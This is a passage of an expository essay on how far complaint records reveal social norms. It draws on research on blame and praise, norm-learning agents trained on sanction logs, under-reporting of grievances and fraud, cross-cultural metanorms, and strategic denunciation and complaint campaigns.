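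People do not praise in the same way that they blame, so thanks and compliments may not supply the evidence that complaints leave out. In a series of studies reported in *Asymmetric morality*, Guglielmo and Malle (2019) asked people how much blame or praise someone deserves for thinking about an act, wanting to do it and planning it. They matched the acts so that people considered the good ones about as good as the bad ones were bad. For example, paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction was about as good as setting fire to one's house for the insurance money was bad. In one study of 55 adults waiting at a transit centre, blame rose from 1.20 for thinking to 1.88 for wanting and 2.51 for planning, on a scale up to 5. Praise changed little, at 1.28, 1.24 and 1.58.

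Across the studies, people consistently graded the three mental states more finely when blaming than when praising, with an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations. The evidence that blame is also stronger than praise was more mixed. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, and some tests found no significant difference.

*Which Matters More*, another paper on blame and praise, attributes the difference in precision to the consequences of mistakes. A person who blames someone wrongly may lose friends or face retaliation, and so has to be ready to justify the accusation. Misplaced praise does the person giving it almost no harm. If that is right, a complaint should contain more detail than a thank-you note about where acceptable behaviour ends. Praise also tends to go to acts well beyond what a norm requires, such as paying a stranger's rent, and not to basic compliance, such as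 leaving a neighbour's house undamaged.

### Is everything else allowed?

A newcomer who has only a list of prohibitions still has to decide about acts that the list leaves out. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Jerry Gaus call an assumption that settles such cases a closure principle. A principle of natural liberty allows whatever no rule forbids, while a principle of residual prohibition forbids whatever no rule permits. Their *Unspoken Rules* (2018) reports experiments in which participants who learned a set of prohibitions tended to treat other acts as allowed, and participants who learned a set of permissions tended to treat other acts as forbidden.

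This is a reasonable inference if a helpful teacher chose the examples. A parent who tells a child three things not to do in a museum presumably mentions the three that matter, so the child can infer that looking at the pictures is fine. But the entries in a complaint file are there because somebody broke a norm and somebody else objected, not because anyone chose them to teach a newcomer the rules. A learner who applied natural liberty to the estate's file would conclude that tenants may light bonfires on the stairs. With residual prohibition, the learner would correctly conclude that bonfires are forbidden, but would also wrongly conclude that tenants may not use the stairs.

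Human newcomers avoid this mistake because they already know a lot about fire and staircases. They might also infer from the complaints about smoke in the lift that the tenants would object to smoke elsewhere. A learner without such knowledge needs another way to tell whether an act draws no complaints because nobody minds it or because nobody does it.

### Counting silence

Acts that are allowed can be distinguished from forbidden acts that nobody commits if someone records the occasions when people could have objected and didn't. If the tenants had a norm against taking the stairs and complained about half of all breaches, the chance of ten people in a row taking the stairs without a complaint would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. After 2,000 uses of the stairs and no complaint, the agent can be confident that there is no such norm, provided that tenants saw these people and felt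 free to object. There are no such occasions to count for the bonfire, so the lack of complaints about it is not evidence either way.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from a log of this kind. The agents play a simple computer game and learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Each can punish others at short range with a beam. Whenever one agent is in range of another and able to fire, it has a sanctioning opportunity, which the log records as disapproval if it fires and approval if it doesn't. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where every moment that another driver is within earshot and doesn't honk would count as approval.

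Each entry in the log has four parts: the agent with the opportunity to punish, the agent it could punish, the context *c*, which is what the first agent saw just before it decided, and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval. Agents change colour according to the work they have recently done, so a single image shows how the other agent has been behaving. The paper compares this to a child with chocolate on its face, whom an adult can scold without having seen the child steal the cookie. All the agents can read the whole log.

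Every agent uses the log to train its own classifier, a neural network Ψ that estimates the probability that the group would punish what it sees in a given context. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible over the *M* entries in the log:

L = (1/M) Σ [−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))].

For each entry, only one of the two terms is nonzero. If an agent punished another (z = 1) and the classifier gave this a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If the classifier gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. If there was no punishment (z = 0), the second term applies, and the loss is larger the higher the probability the classifier gave to punishment.

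Without the silent entries, the log would contain only punishments, like a file containing only complaints. The second term of the formula would then vanish, and the classifier could reduce its loss to zero by predicting punishment for everything.

Treating silence as approval also creates a difficulty, because people let many breaches pass. Suppose agents punish free-riders on 5% of opportunities and punish on 1% of opportunities overall. A classifier that minimised the loss above would give free-riding a 0.05 probability of punishment and, with a cut-off of 0.5, count it as approved. Vinitsky and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on samples of punished and unpunished events, giving the two sets equal total weight. An ideal classifier would then score free-riding at about 0.84. With this weighting, a score above 0.5 means that agents punish the behaviour more often than average,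 so a norm can show up in the log even if people seldom enforce it.

The classifier affects behaviour through an extra reward. An agent that punishes another gains a bonus α if its classifier gives punishment a probability of at least 0.5, and otherwise loses β, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. It gets no extra reward for not punishing or for obeying a norm. Agents learn to comply only because they lose time and points when they are punished.

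### What the agents learned

These agents were tested in two games that require cooperation. In the first, 16 agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. The group does best if everyone plants the same colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. All of them would also rather eat than plant. In the second game, the agents have to clean up pollution before apples will grow. There are two kinds of pollution, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing, so the agents need to agree on which one to clean.

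In both games, groups with classifiers were more likely than groups of ordinary learning agents to settle on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished. In the berry game, free-riders and agents that planted a different colour became more likely to be punished than agents that planted the dominant one.

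The groups didn't always agree on a good norm. In some runs they settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues explain this as a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to plant blue early on and to punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn the pattern and the agents enforce it, which strengthens it. An outsider who read the log of such a group could correctly infer a norm in favour of blue berries, but not that any agent preferred them. Real complaints may likewise come from people enforcing what they take to be the group's rule.

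In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers at a fixed point. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers could not establish why, but they suggest two possible explanations. One is that agents stopped free-riding quickly but kept firing at random for a while, so the classifiers were trained on examples of cooperative agents being hit and learned to recommend punishing them. The other is that once a group has suppressed a behaviour, the log contains no new examples of it, so the classifier forgets how to respond to it and the behaviour can return.

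If forgetting is the cause, the agents had the same problem as the managing agent with no complaints about bonfires on file. A system that kept retraining on recent complaints could forget the norms that people follow most consistently. Freezing the classifier prevents this but also stops it from adapting when norms change.

Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than the ordinary agents, but not as well as agents with the full log. Even the full log depends on conditions that human groups rarely meet. The game defines exactly which events are sanctions, and colour makes past behaviour visible. Agents sometimes fire to drive a rival away from food, so some entries in the log are misleading. But no agent withholds a sanction because it fears the offender or expects the sanction to achieve nothing.

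### Practice from pointless rules

If people rarely break the norms that matter most, a group also gets little practice in enforcing them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies whether trivial norms can provide that practice. It uses "silly rule" to mean one with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as what colour to wear to a funeral.

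Their agents foraged for berries of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 time steps and then cut the reward for each later berry from 4 points to 1, so an agent had great difficulty working out which berry was poisonous. The researchers compared groups with no rule, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a taboo on both that berry and a harmless one. An agent that ate a taboo berry looked a different colour to the others. An agent that punished an offender gained a net 15 points and the offender lost 35, while an agent that punished an innocent one lost 20.

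The taboo on poison helped because agents could learn to avoid the poisonous berry from immediate punishment, without discovering its delayed effects. Adding the pointless taboo helped agents learn to punish violations and comply with the taboos faster and more reliably, and groups had better results in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected this because a second taboo gives agents more practice at finding offenders, aiming and firing, which are the same skills whichever berry the offender ate.

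They built on an earlier simulation by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, in which silly rules had a different benefit. Its agents had to judge whether their group still enforced its important rules, and silly rules that were little burden to follow gave them more opportunities to find out. Groups with such rules were more stable when something reduced their members' confidence in enforcement. On the estate, frequent complaints about badly folded cardboard in the recycling bins might similarly show that the tenants hold one another to rules, including rules that nobody has broken lately.

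The same complaints would not show which of the tenants' rules matter. Köster and colleagues give the example of some Latin American groups who add ash when they cook maize. They generally explain this only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A cook who left out the ash and a mourner who wore the wrong colour might receive the same rebuke. The foraging agents also could not tell which of their two taboos mattered, unless they had learned about the poison for themselves. But they had an advantage over anyone who reads a complaint file, because the game marked every offender and they never had to infer the rules.

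## Which wrongs never become complaints, and whose?

On the invented estate, the same share of breaches led to a complaint under both norms. Real reporting rates, however, vary with the kind of wrong, who suffers it and who commits it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) points out that city complaint lines have this problem, because a neighbourhood with fewer reports may have fewer incidents, or its residents may report fewer of them. Leaving aside people who complain too readily or for gain, wrongs are lost at several points between the injury and the record.

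### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. The first is naming, in which people tell themselves that an experience has harmed them. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, so they did not see their disease as an injury they could complain about.

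Blaming turns a recognised injury into a grievance, because the injured person now holds somebody else at fault and believes that something could be done about it. A worker who knows that their lungs are damaged but puts it down to bad luck has no grievance. Claiming means telling the person or organisation responsible and asking for a remedy. A worker who blames the manufacturer but tells only their family has a grievance but has not made a claim. A claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects it, even in part.

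Felstiner and colleagues argue that most wrongs drop out early in the process that leads to a complaint. In their hypothetical example, 30% of people exposed to radiation develop cancer, but only 10% of those exposed know that they are ill. Two thirds of the people with cancer therefore cannot blame anyone for it. Unnoticed injuries are hard to count, because a researcher who asks about symptoms may make people notice them. Unnoticed personal slights are even harder to count, because they have no physical symptoms that a doctor could check.

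They also expect social position to affect every step, so they have reason to doubt reforms that only make the last step easier, since these may mostly help people who have already got through the earlier steps. A simpler complaint form from the managing agent would help tenants who already blame the landlord for damp, but not those who think damp walls are normal.

### How many grievances become claims

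*Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1980) measured the later steps in a telephone survey of 5,147 households in five US federal court districts. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the household had had any of 33 types of problem in the previous three years, and excluded most problems worth less than $1,000. They then asked whether the household had sought redress from the other side and what had happened.

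About 42% of households reported at least one grievance. Of the grievances that had ended by the interview, 71.8% had led to a claim, and 62.6% of those claims became disputes because they were rejected or resisted. The table shows what happened to 1,000 grievances of each type. Torts here are injuries and damage, including car accidents.

| Type of grievance | Claims | Disputes | Used a lawyer | Went to court |
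|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 718 | 449 | 103 | 50 |
| Torts | 857 | 201 | 116 | 38 |
| Discrimination | 294 | 216 | 29 | 8 |
| Problems after divorce | 879 | 765 | 588 | 451 |

A grievance after a divorce was therefore about 56 times as likely to reach a court as a grievance about discrimination. Someone who learned about American life from court files would read a lot about former spouses and very little about employers who turned people away because of their race. Few tort claims became disputes. Miller and Sarat think this is because insurance companies settle most of them routinely, so a small number of disputes can also mean that redress is easy to get.

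Only 29.4% of discrimination grievances led to a claim, compared with between 80% and 95% for every other main type of problem. Of those who did claim, 58% got nothing. Miller and Sarat suggest several reasons why people don't claim. Someone who has been refused a job needs a job more than a remedy, and may not want to work for that employer anyway. People who complain may become known as troublemakers even if they win, and some blame themselves or are unsure whether their experience counts as discrimination. People who had faced discrimination before were less likely to claim the next time, unless the earlier grievance had led to a dispute.

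Households with incomes above $30,000 were also about 20 percentage points more likely to make a claim than those with incomes below $10,000, after allowing for the type of problem and other differences. Black households were 24 points less likely than white ones to claim over consumer problems and 22 points less likely to claim over torts, but about 17 points more likely to claim over discrimination. A single correction factor for each group would therefore be wrong, because a group can claim less often than others over one kind of wrong and more often over another.

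In the earlier studies that Miller and Sarat reviewed, the share of grievances that led to a claim ranged from 33% for consumer problems in 34 cities to 87% for car accidents in New York. It was 40% among low-income consumers in New York and 80% for faulty household appliances in Denver. Some of this variation comes from the studies' different definitions of grievances and claims, rather than from the people interviewed. Differences in the stakes probably explain some of it too. In Miller and Sarat's own survey, which left out smaller losses, 87% of consumer grievances led to a claim.

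All these percentages cover only people who already felt wronged. A household that had not noticed that its loan contract was unfair would have reported no problem, so the survey would not have counted it as having a grievance. The share of *wrongs* that lead to a claim must therefore be lower than 71.8%, but this survey could not measure how much lower.

### Measuring discrimination complaints again

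The 29% figure became well known, and other scholars tried to explain it. Kritzer, Vidmar and Bogart (1991), in *To Confront or Not to Confront*, reanalyzed the same data and found that much of the gap came from how Miller and Sarat had defined a claim. For consumer problems, Miller and Sarat had counted any complaint, on the assumption that a customer who complains wants something done. For discrimination, they had counted a complaint only if the person had gone to a government agency or asked for something specific. When Kritzer and his co-authors counted every complaint about discrimination, the rate rose to 57%. Miller and Sarat had reported that another 26.6% of people with these grievances complained without asking for anything, but had left these people out of the main figure.

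At 57%, discrimination still had the lowest rate of any main type of problem. The average also includes settings with very different rates, which Kritzer and colleagues compared with surveys from Ontario, Canada, and Victoria, Australia.

| Setting of the discrimination | United States | Ontario | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 31% | 19% | 43% |
| Jobs | 63% | 37% | 47% |
| Education | 72% | 64% | 55% |

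The order is the same in all three places, although the Victorian figures for housing and education rest on only 7 and 11 cases. Within employment, people in Ontario complained about 57% of problems with pay or working conditions, but only 29% of cases where they lost a job or failed to get one. The gap was wider in Victoria, at 93% against 19%, but those figures also rest on very few cases.

Kritzer and his co-authors suggest an explanation based on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving a bad situation (exit) and speaking up about it (voice). A family cannot easily leave the public school system, so it complains. Someone refused a flat by one landlord can try another instead of complaining. Fear of retaliation explains the pattern less well, because people complained more about jobs they still had, where an employer could punish them. The researchers had no data to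 test either idea. If they are right about exit, the managing agent's file will contain complaints from people who live in the block and almost nothing from people who were refused a flat there.

### Telling others instead of the offender

Surveys about the past three years depend on memory and mostly concern serious, legally recognised problems. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults answered a short questionnaire on their phones every evening for two weeks, describing behaviour they had thought wrong that day and how they had responded. They reported 1,507 violations, including some they had only heard about.

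Gossip was the most common response, but spoken gossip is almost never recorded. Participants, who could give more than one answer, told someone else about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. When they had been present at the violation, and so could object on the spot, gossip and confrontation were about equally common, at 45.9% and 42.6%. One or two weeks later, gossip was still well ahead.

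Victims were much more likely than onlookers to confront the offender, although both groups reported similar urges to punish. Participants were more likely to confront people whose welfare they valued, and less likely to confront people more powerful than themselves. A record of direct objections would therefore overrepresent wrongs among friends and relatives and underrepresent wrongs by bosses and landlords.

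The worse participants thought an act was, the more they gossiped about the offender and the less they confronted them. Molho and colleagues think people take a serious violation as a sign that the offender might retaliate. The effect on confrontation was small (a coefficient of −0.15, *p* = 0.034), and the evidence for it was weaker than for the effect of power. If the coefficient is a change in log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, each extra point on the five-point scale of wrongness lowers the odds of confrontation by about 14%. Someone with a 40% chance of confronting an offender over an act rated 1 would have a 27% chance over an act rated 5.

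The number of direct complaints can therefore fall as wrongs become more serious. With those chances, 100 trivial wrongs in the block would lead to 40 confrontations and 100 grave ones to 27. If grave wrongs were also rarer, with only 20 in the block, they would lead to about 5. An observer who judged how much people mind by the number of objections would wrongly conclude that they mind trivial wrongs more. Complaints to authorities may not follow this pattern, since an authority can offer protection or a refund that a confrontation cannot.

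The participants also knew while keeping the diary that researchers wanted to hear about bad behaviour, which may have made them notice more of it and respond more often. They were fairly well educated and two thirds were women, so other groups might divide their disapproval differently between gossip and confrontation.

### Where it is proper to confront

Countries differ in which responses to a norm violation people consider appropriate. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) studied "metanorms", or norms about how to enforce norms. They asked 22,863 people about ten scenes, such as someone listening to music through headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future or do nothing.

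Participants in 31 countries gave doing nothing the highest average rating of the four responses, while those in the other 26 preferred the angry remark. The scenes were mostly mild, and people everywhere thought inaction less appropriate when the behaviour was worse. Still, a witness who says nothing may be following a norm against interfering, and may disapprove as strongly as one who speaks up. This is a problem for learners that treat silence as approval, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did.

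In countries where people rated gossip as more appropriate, they tended to rate the other sanctions as less appropriate. Across countries, ratings of gossip had a correlation of −0.72 with ratings of physical confrontation, −0.50 with verbal confrontation and −0.57 with avoidance. The researchers had standardised each person's ratings, which pushes such correlations downwards, so the true trade-off is probably weaker. People in richer countries rated gossip as more appropriate and physical confrontation as less appropriate.

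In countries where people approved more of a sanction, they also said they used it more often, with correlations from 0.40 for verbal confrontation to 0.60 for gossip. Two blocks of flats in different countries could therefore have the same norm about noise and the same number of loud nights but leave quite different records. If tenants in one block confronted noisy neighbours and tenants in the other gossiped about them, an outsider who collected only direct complaints might conclude that nobody in the second block minds noise. The comparison between countries is only a rough guide, because the researchers used convenience samples that included many students.

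Eriksson and colleagues also found that people in almost every country thought verbal confrontation more appropriate the worse the behaviour was. In the Dutch diaries, however, people confronted offenders slightly less often over worse behaviour. Both results could be true if people think someone should speak up about a serious wrong but would rather not do it themselves. Eriksson's participants were also judging scenes on paper, so they faced no risk of retaliation.

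Emotions affect which wrongs people confront. In *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 17,774 participants in 56 countries in the same project. Anger was consistently the strongest emotional predictor of judging confrontation appropriate. In the Dutch study, anger was associated with more punishment of every kind, while disgust was associated more with gossip and avoidance than with confrontation. Direct complaints may therefore underrepresent acts that disgust people, compared with acts that anger them.

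### Fraud victims who complained and those who did not

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compares complaints with lists of everyone defrauded in nine US cases, a comparison none of the studies above could make. Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, identified the victims from the companies' customer databases. The complaints came from Consumer Sentinel, a database that collects them from government agencies and private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus. Some of the cases appear below.

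| Case | Average loss | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (a company Raval could not name) | $40–90 | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 |
| Ideal (charges to payday loan applicants) | $30–40 | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 |
| Guidance (business coaching) | $1,600–8,000 | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunities) | $2,800 | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 |

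Case B produced about 16 times as many complaints as MoneyNow but had nearly 7,000 times as many victims. If its victims had complained at MoneyNow's rate, they would have filed about 1.8 million complaints. Here the complaint rate rises steeply with the size of the loss, which limits what we can conclude from the Dutch diaries. People may avoid confronting someone over a serious wrong and still report a large loss to an authority. But the cases also differ in other ways. Some of Ideal's victims may never have noticed a $30 charge on a bank statement and so, in Felstiner and colleagues' terms, never named the injury.

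Raval then asked whether complaints came from the same places as victims. He had no information about the race of individual victims, so he compared postal areas. As the Black share of an area's residents rose from 0 to 100%, complaints per victim fell by 61%, after allowing for income, education, age and other characteristics. For the same rise in the Hispanic share, they fell by 43%. The decline was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black residents and in five for Hispanic residents.

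In the Ideal case, areas with a Black majority had 2.6 times as many victims per head as the national average, but only 1.8 times as many complaints. An investigator relying on complaints could have identified the right places but underestimated how badly the fraud had hit them. Raval used the estimates to reweight national complaint totals for 2015. Heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints per head than areas with few Black residents, but after reweighting, their estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high.

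The gap was still there in cases with large losses, where victims will almost certainly notice that thousands of dollars are gone and have good reason to find out where to complain. This makes it less likely that the gap exists because residents of these areas don't know that they have been defrauded or where to report it. Distrust of government does not explain the gap well either, because Black and Hispanic respondents to a national survey were at least as likely as white respondents to trust people in government, and complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus followed a similar pattern. Raval finds limited evidence for a broader explanation based on alienation. In the same survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.

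Surveys of individuals give a less clear picture. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used national fraud surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 and found that Latino victims were less likely to complain than others, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups as a whole were not statistically significant. This does not refute Raval's result, because the two studies counted different things. Anderson counted complaints to anyone beyond family and friends, which 45% of victims made. Most went to the seller, the manufacturer or a payment company, and fewer than 3% to a government body. Groups could therefore differ a great deal in how often they complain to authorities without much effect on their overall complaint rates.

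For someone who has only a government file, the difference between 45% and 3% matters at least as much as the difference between groups. Complaint rates also varied with the kind of fraud. About a fifth of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. Perhaps the weight-loss buyers were embarrassed, or blamed themselves when the product failed.

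### A wrong without a name

Some people know that something is wrong but cannot report it, because nobody has a word for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job because a professor had sexually harassed her. *Hermeneutical Injustice: Distortion and Conceptual Aptness* recounts that Wood applied for unemployment insurance and had to explain why she had quit. The concept of sexual harassment was not yet in common use, and the form listed nothing like it. She gave "personal reasons", and the authorities turned her down.

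Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a gap in the shared stock of concepts, "a lacuna where the name of a distinctive social experience should be", puts people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience or explaining it to others. This kind of naming differs from Felstiner and colleagues' first step. Wood had been miserable enough to leave, so she presumably knew that she had been harmed and by whom. But she lacked the words to make a claim that an official would understand.

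Her case left a record, but anyone searching the file for complaints about conduct at work would have passed over it. Thousands of similar forms would not have helped, since "personal reasons" also covers people who moved house or fell ill. Asking for more detail might have brought out some of what happened, if the person asking was willing to listen and the applicant was willing to say it.

The term "sexual harassment" came from a meeting of women who wanted to hold a public event about experiences like Wood's and needed a name for them. Once people have such a name, complaints can increase even if the conduct does not. Miller and Sarat thought that public attention had probably made people more likely to see their treatment as discrimination, and might also have made employers and landlords discriminate less. Complaints could then rise while discrimination became rarer.

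## How far are complaints strategic?

Records omit many complaints that people had good reason to make, and they include some that are strategic. A complaint is strategic if someone makes it at least partly for a purpose other than upholding the norm it cites. For example, a tenant might report an upstairs neighbour's loud music because it breaks the lease, but also because a cousin would like the neighbour's flat. That complaint is strategic even if the music was as loud as the tenant claims.

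People have at least four strategic reasons to complain: to gain something or hurt someone, to look good, to change a policy, or to avoid seeming disloyal. These motives distort a record in different ways, and some make it much harder than others for an observer to learn norms from it.

### Denouncing for gain and revenge

*Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann, 2017) studies people who reported others to the authorities in the early years of the Spanish Inquisition and in seventeenth-century Russia. These denouncers were seldom victims, because the typical offence was something like a heretical remark or an insult to the tsar. Bergemann distinguishes two ways in which authorities obtain reports. In the coercion model, authorities use threats or rewards, and people denounce others in response. In the volunteer model, authorities offer nothing but are willing to listen, and people make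 reports to harm rivals and neighbours they dislike.

A change in the Inquisition's rules allowed Bergemann to compare the two. The inquisitors were looking for conversos (Jews who had converted to Christianity, and their descendants) who secretly kept Jewish practices. At first, they announced a grace period in each village, usually 30 days. Anyone who told them everything during that time, including what they knew about others, was supposed to escape trial and burning. In 1500 they stopped offering this protection but kept inviting denunciations. The table compares 171 denunciations from before the change with 297 from after, all from the area around Soria in north-central Spain.

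| | Before 1500 (pressure to denounce) | From 1500 (no such pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| Accused lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Accused had a close relationship with the denouncer | 27% | 51% |
| Accused was already dead | 25% | 5% |
| Accusation concerned Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
| Denouncer named more than one person | 23% | 13% |

People under pressure often named the dead or distant acquaintances, and they cited the offence that inquisitors most wanted to hear about. When they were not under pressure, they accused people they knew. Bergemann attributes this to local rivalry, since harming a distant stranger brings little advantage at home. But neighbours also see more of one another's conduct, so honest witnesses would produce some of the same pattern. The files do not show how the cases ended, so we cannot tell from them how many accusations were true.

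Pressure can lead people to accuse those who are socially closer to them. Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev found this in *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, which analysed a 1335 trial of Waldensians, members of a Christian movement that the Church considered heretical, in the Italian town of Giaveno. Pressure also led people increasingly to name those whom others had already denounced, so later accusations against the same person could add little information.

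The Russian files do include the results of investigations. People had to report treasonable words or deeds against the tsar, but in practice those who kept quiet had little to fear, so Bergemann treats ordinary denouncers as volunteers. Prisoners, however, believed a report might get them out of jail. Officials concluded that 74% of the 177 denunciations by prisoners and people under arrest were false, compared with 28% of the 234 by free people. Nearly a third of the denunciations by people in custody did not name a culprit.

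Some of those who admitted lying explained why. Among prisoners, 65% said they had wanted a benefit, such as release or an end to a beating, and 2% mentioned spite. Among free people, 18% mentioned a benefit and 18% mentioned spite. These verdicts and confessions are rough evidence, because officials could jail or torture both the accuser and the accused.

How an authority responds to complaints therefore affects what people send it. If the managing agent paid tenants for each report, the file might come to resemble the prisoners' denunciations. If the agent evicted people on the strength of one letter, tenants could write one to get someone they had a grudge against evicted. Bergemann notes that a denouncer can do less harm where accused people have a right to due process, although an investigation can still cost an innocent person money and damage their reputation.

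### Complaining to look trustworthy

Someone who objects to selfishness may also be advertising that they are not selfish themselves. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models how this could work. One person has to decide whether to trust another, who may be trustworthy or exploitative. Before the decision, the second person has a chance to punish somebody else's selfish act. People who punish sometimes lose little by it and sometimes lose a lot. Trustworthy people are more often in a position to lose little, for instance because they have more partners to protect them from retaliation. If people punish only when they would lose little, punishing is a sign of trustworthiness.

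In one of the paper's simulations, punishing is cheap for 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. Let the expected benefit of trusting be 1 and the expected loss be 2, with both figures already taking account of how common each type is. The average payoff from trusting is then

someone who punished: 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

someone who did not: 0.6 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2.

It pays to trust only the punishers, so it can be worth punishing in order to be trusted. Now suppose that people can also help a stranger, and that helping is cheap for 80% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones. The payoffs become

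someone who punished but did not help: 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = −0.1

someone who helped but did not punish: 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.3.

When people can judge trustworthiness by whether someone helps, punishing no longer earns trust. The model therefore predicts that people will punish less when they have a better way to show they are trustworthy.

Jordan and colleagues tested this in an online game for money. A bystander could pay to fine someone who had refused to share with a stranger. Another player, who knew what the bystander had done, then decided how much money to entrust to them. When punishing was the only signal, players sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 points more. When bystanders could also share money themselves, the proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%. In that case, players sent punishers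 only 4 points more, and punishers were no more likely than others to give money back.

About a quarter of the punishment disappeared once people had a better way to look good, even though the selfish act was the same. A record of objections could similarly shrink without any change in the norm. For example, tenants on the estate who had just spent a Saturday clearing the shared garden might write fewer letters about litter.

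Anonymity may not completely remove this motive. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, ran seven anonymous online experiments in which 8,440 people rated their outrage at someone who kept 30 cents instead of sharing it equally with a stranger. Nobody who read the ratings could identify or reward the person who gave them. Even so, the average rating was 35.18 out of 100 among people who were given no chance to share money of their own, and 30.22 among people who were. Being able to express outrage made no difference to how many people shared.

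Jordan and Rand explain this as a habit. Other people are usually watching, and checking each time takes effort, so people often react as though their reputation were at stake. A few participants may have misunderstood the game, but in the last experiment the difference remained among the 83% who correctly said that no other player could affect their pay. It was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The experiments could not show whether people felt more outrage or only reported more. If they felt more, someone could write a sincere anonymous letter and still be influenced by what the neighbours would think.

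An audience can also discourage complaints. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, describe a punisher who cares about the direct consequences of an act and about what others will conclude from it. Leaving out some notation, the value of an act *a* is

U(a) = U_direct(a) + r · P(desired impression | a),

where *r* is how much the punisher cares about the audience. To estimate the last term, the punisher imagines an observer reasoning backwards from the act to its motives, much as the observers of Paji and Tudo did.

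Suppose a tenant wants to seem unselfish and is thinking of reporting a neighbour. In this invented example, *r* is 4 and the report is worth 1 to the tenant before any reward.

| Reward for reporting | Direct value | Chance of seeming unselfish | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Small (worth 1) | 2 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Large (worth 5) | 6 | 0.1 | 6.4 |

A small reward makes reporting less attractive to the tenant, because it harms the tenant's image more than it is worth. The psychologist Tage Rai found this pattern in experiments. People were less willing to punish an unfair stranger if they would receive a small payment for it. When people imagined acting against a co-worker for insider trading, a small reward reduced their willingness and a very large one restored it. The model by Radkani and colleagues reproduces these results, but they did not search for the settings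 that best fit the data. They aimed only to show that one framework could account for all the patterns. If the model is right, some true complaints are never recorded because the people who could make them would benefit too visibly.

### Campaigns and prolific complainants

People who want to change a policy have a reason to complain often, because officials and journalists count complaints. If complaining takes little effort, a few determined people can file most of the complaints on record.

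*Airport Noise NIMBYism* (2016), by Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell of the free-market Mercatus Center, describes an extreme case of a few people making most of the complaints. Reagan National Airport, near Washington, received 8,760 noise complaints in 2015, and 6,852 of them (78%) came from one house, almost 19 a day. Similarly, The Washington Post examined more than 1,000 challenges to school library books from the 2021–22 school year and reported in 2023 that 11 people had filed about 60% of them.

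These people may have been sincere. A household under a flight path may hear every plane, and a parent who files dozens of objections may have found dozens of books offensive. But nobody could use the totals to estimate how widely others share their view. Counting each complainant once would be better for that purpose, and would reduce the airport's 6,852 complaints to a single household's objection.

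This remedy does not work when a campaign recruits many people. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, received roughly 14,000 complaints about indecent programmes in 2002 and more than 240,000 in 2003. In December 2004 the trade magazine Mediaweek published the Commission's estimate that one campaign group, the Parents Television Council, was responsible for 99.8% of the 2003 complaints. That would leave about 480 from everyone else, not far above the few hundred a year that the Commission received in 2000 and 2001. Someone who saw only the totals for 2002 and 2003 might have concluded that Americans had suddenly become much less tolerant, or that television had become much coarser.

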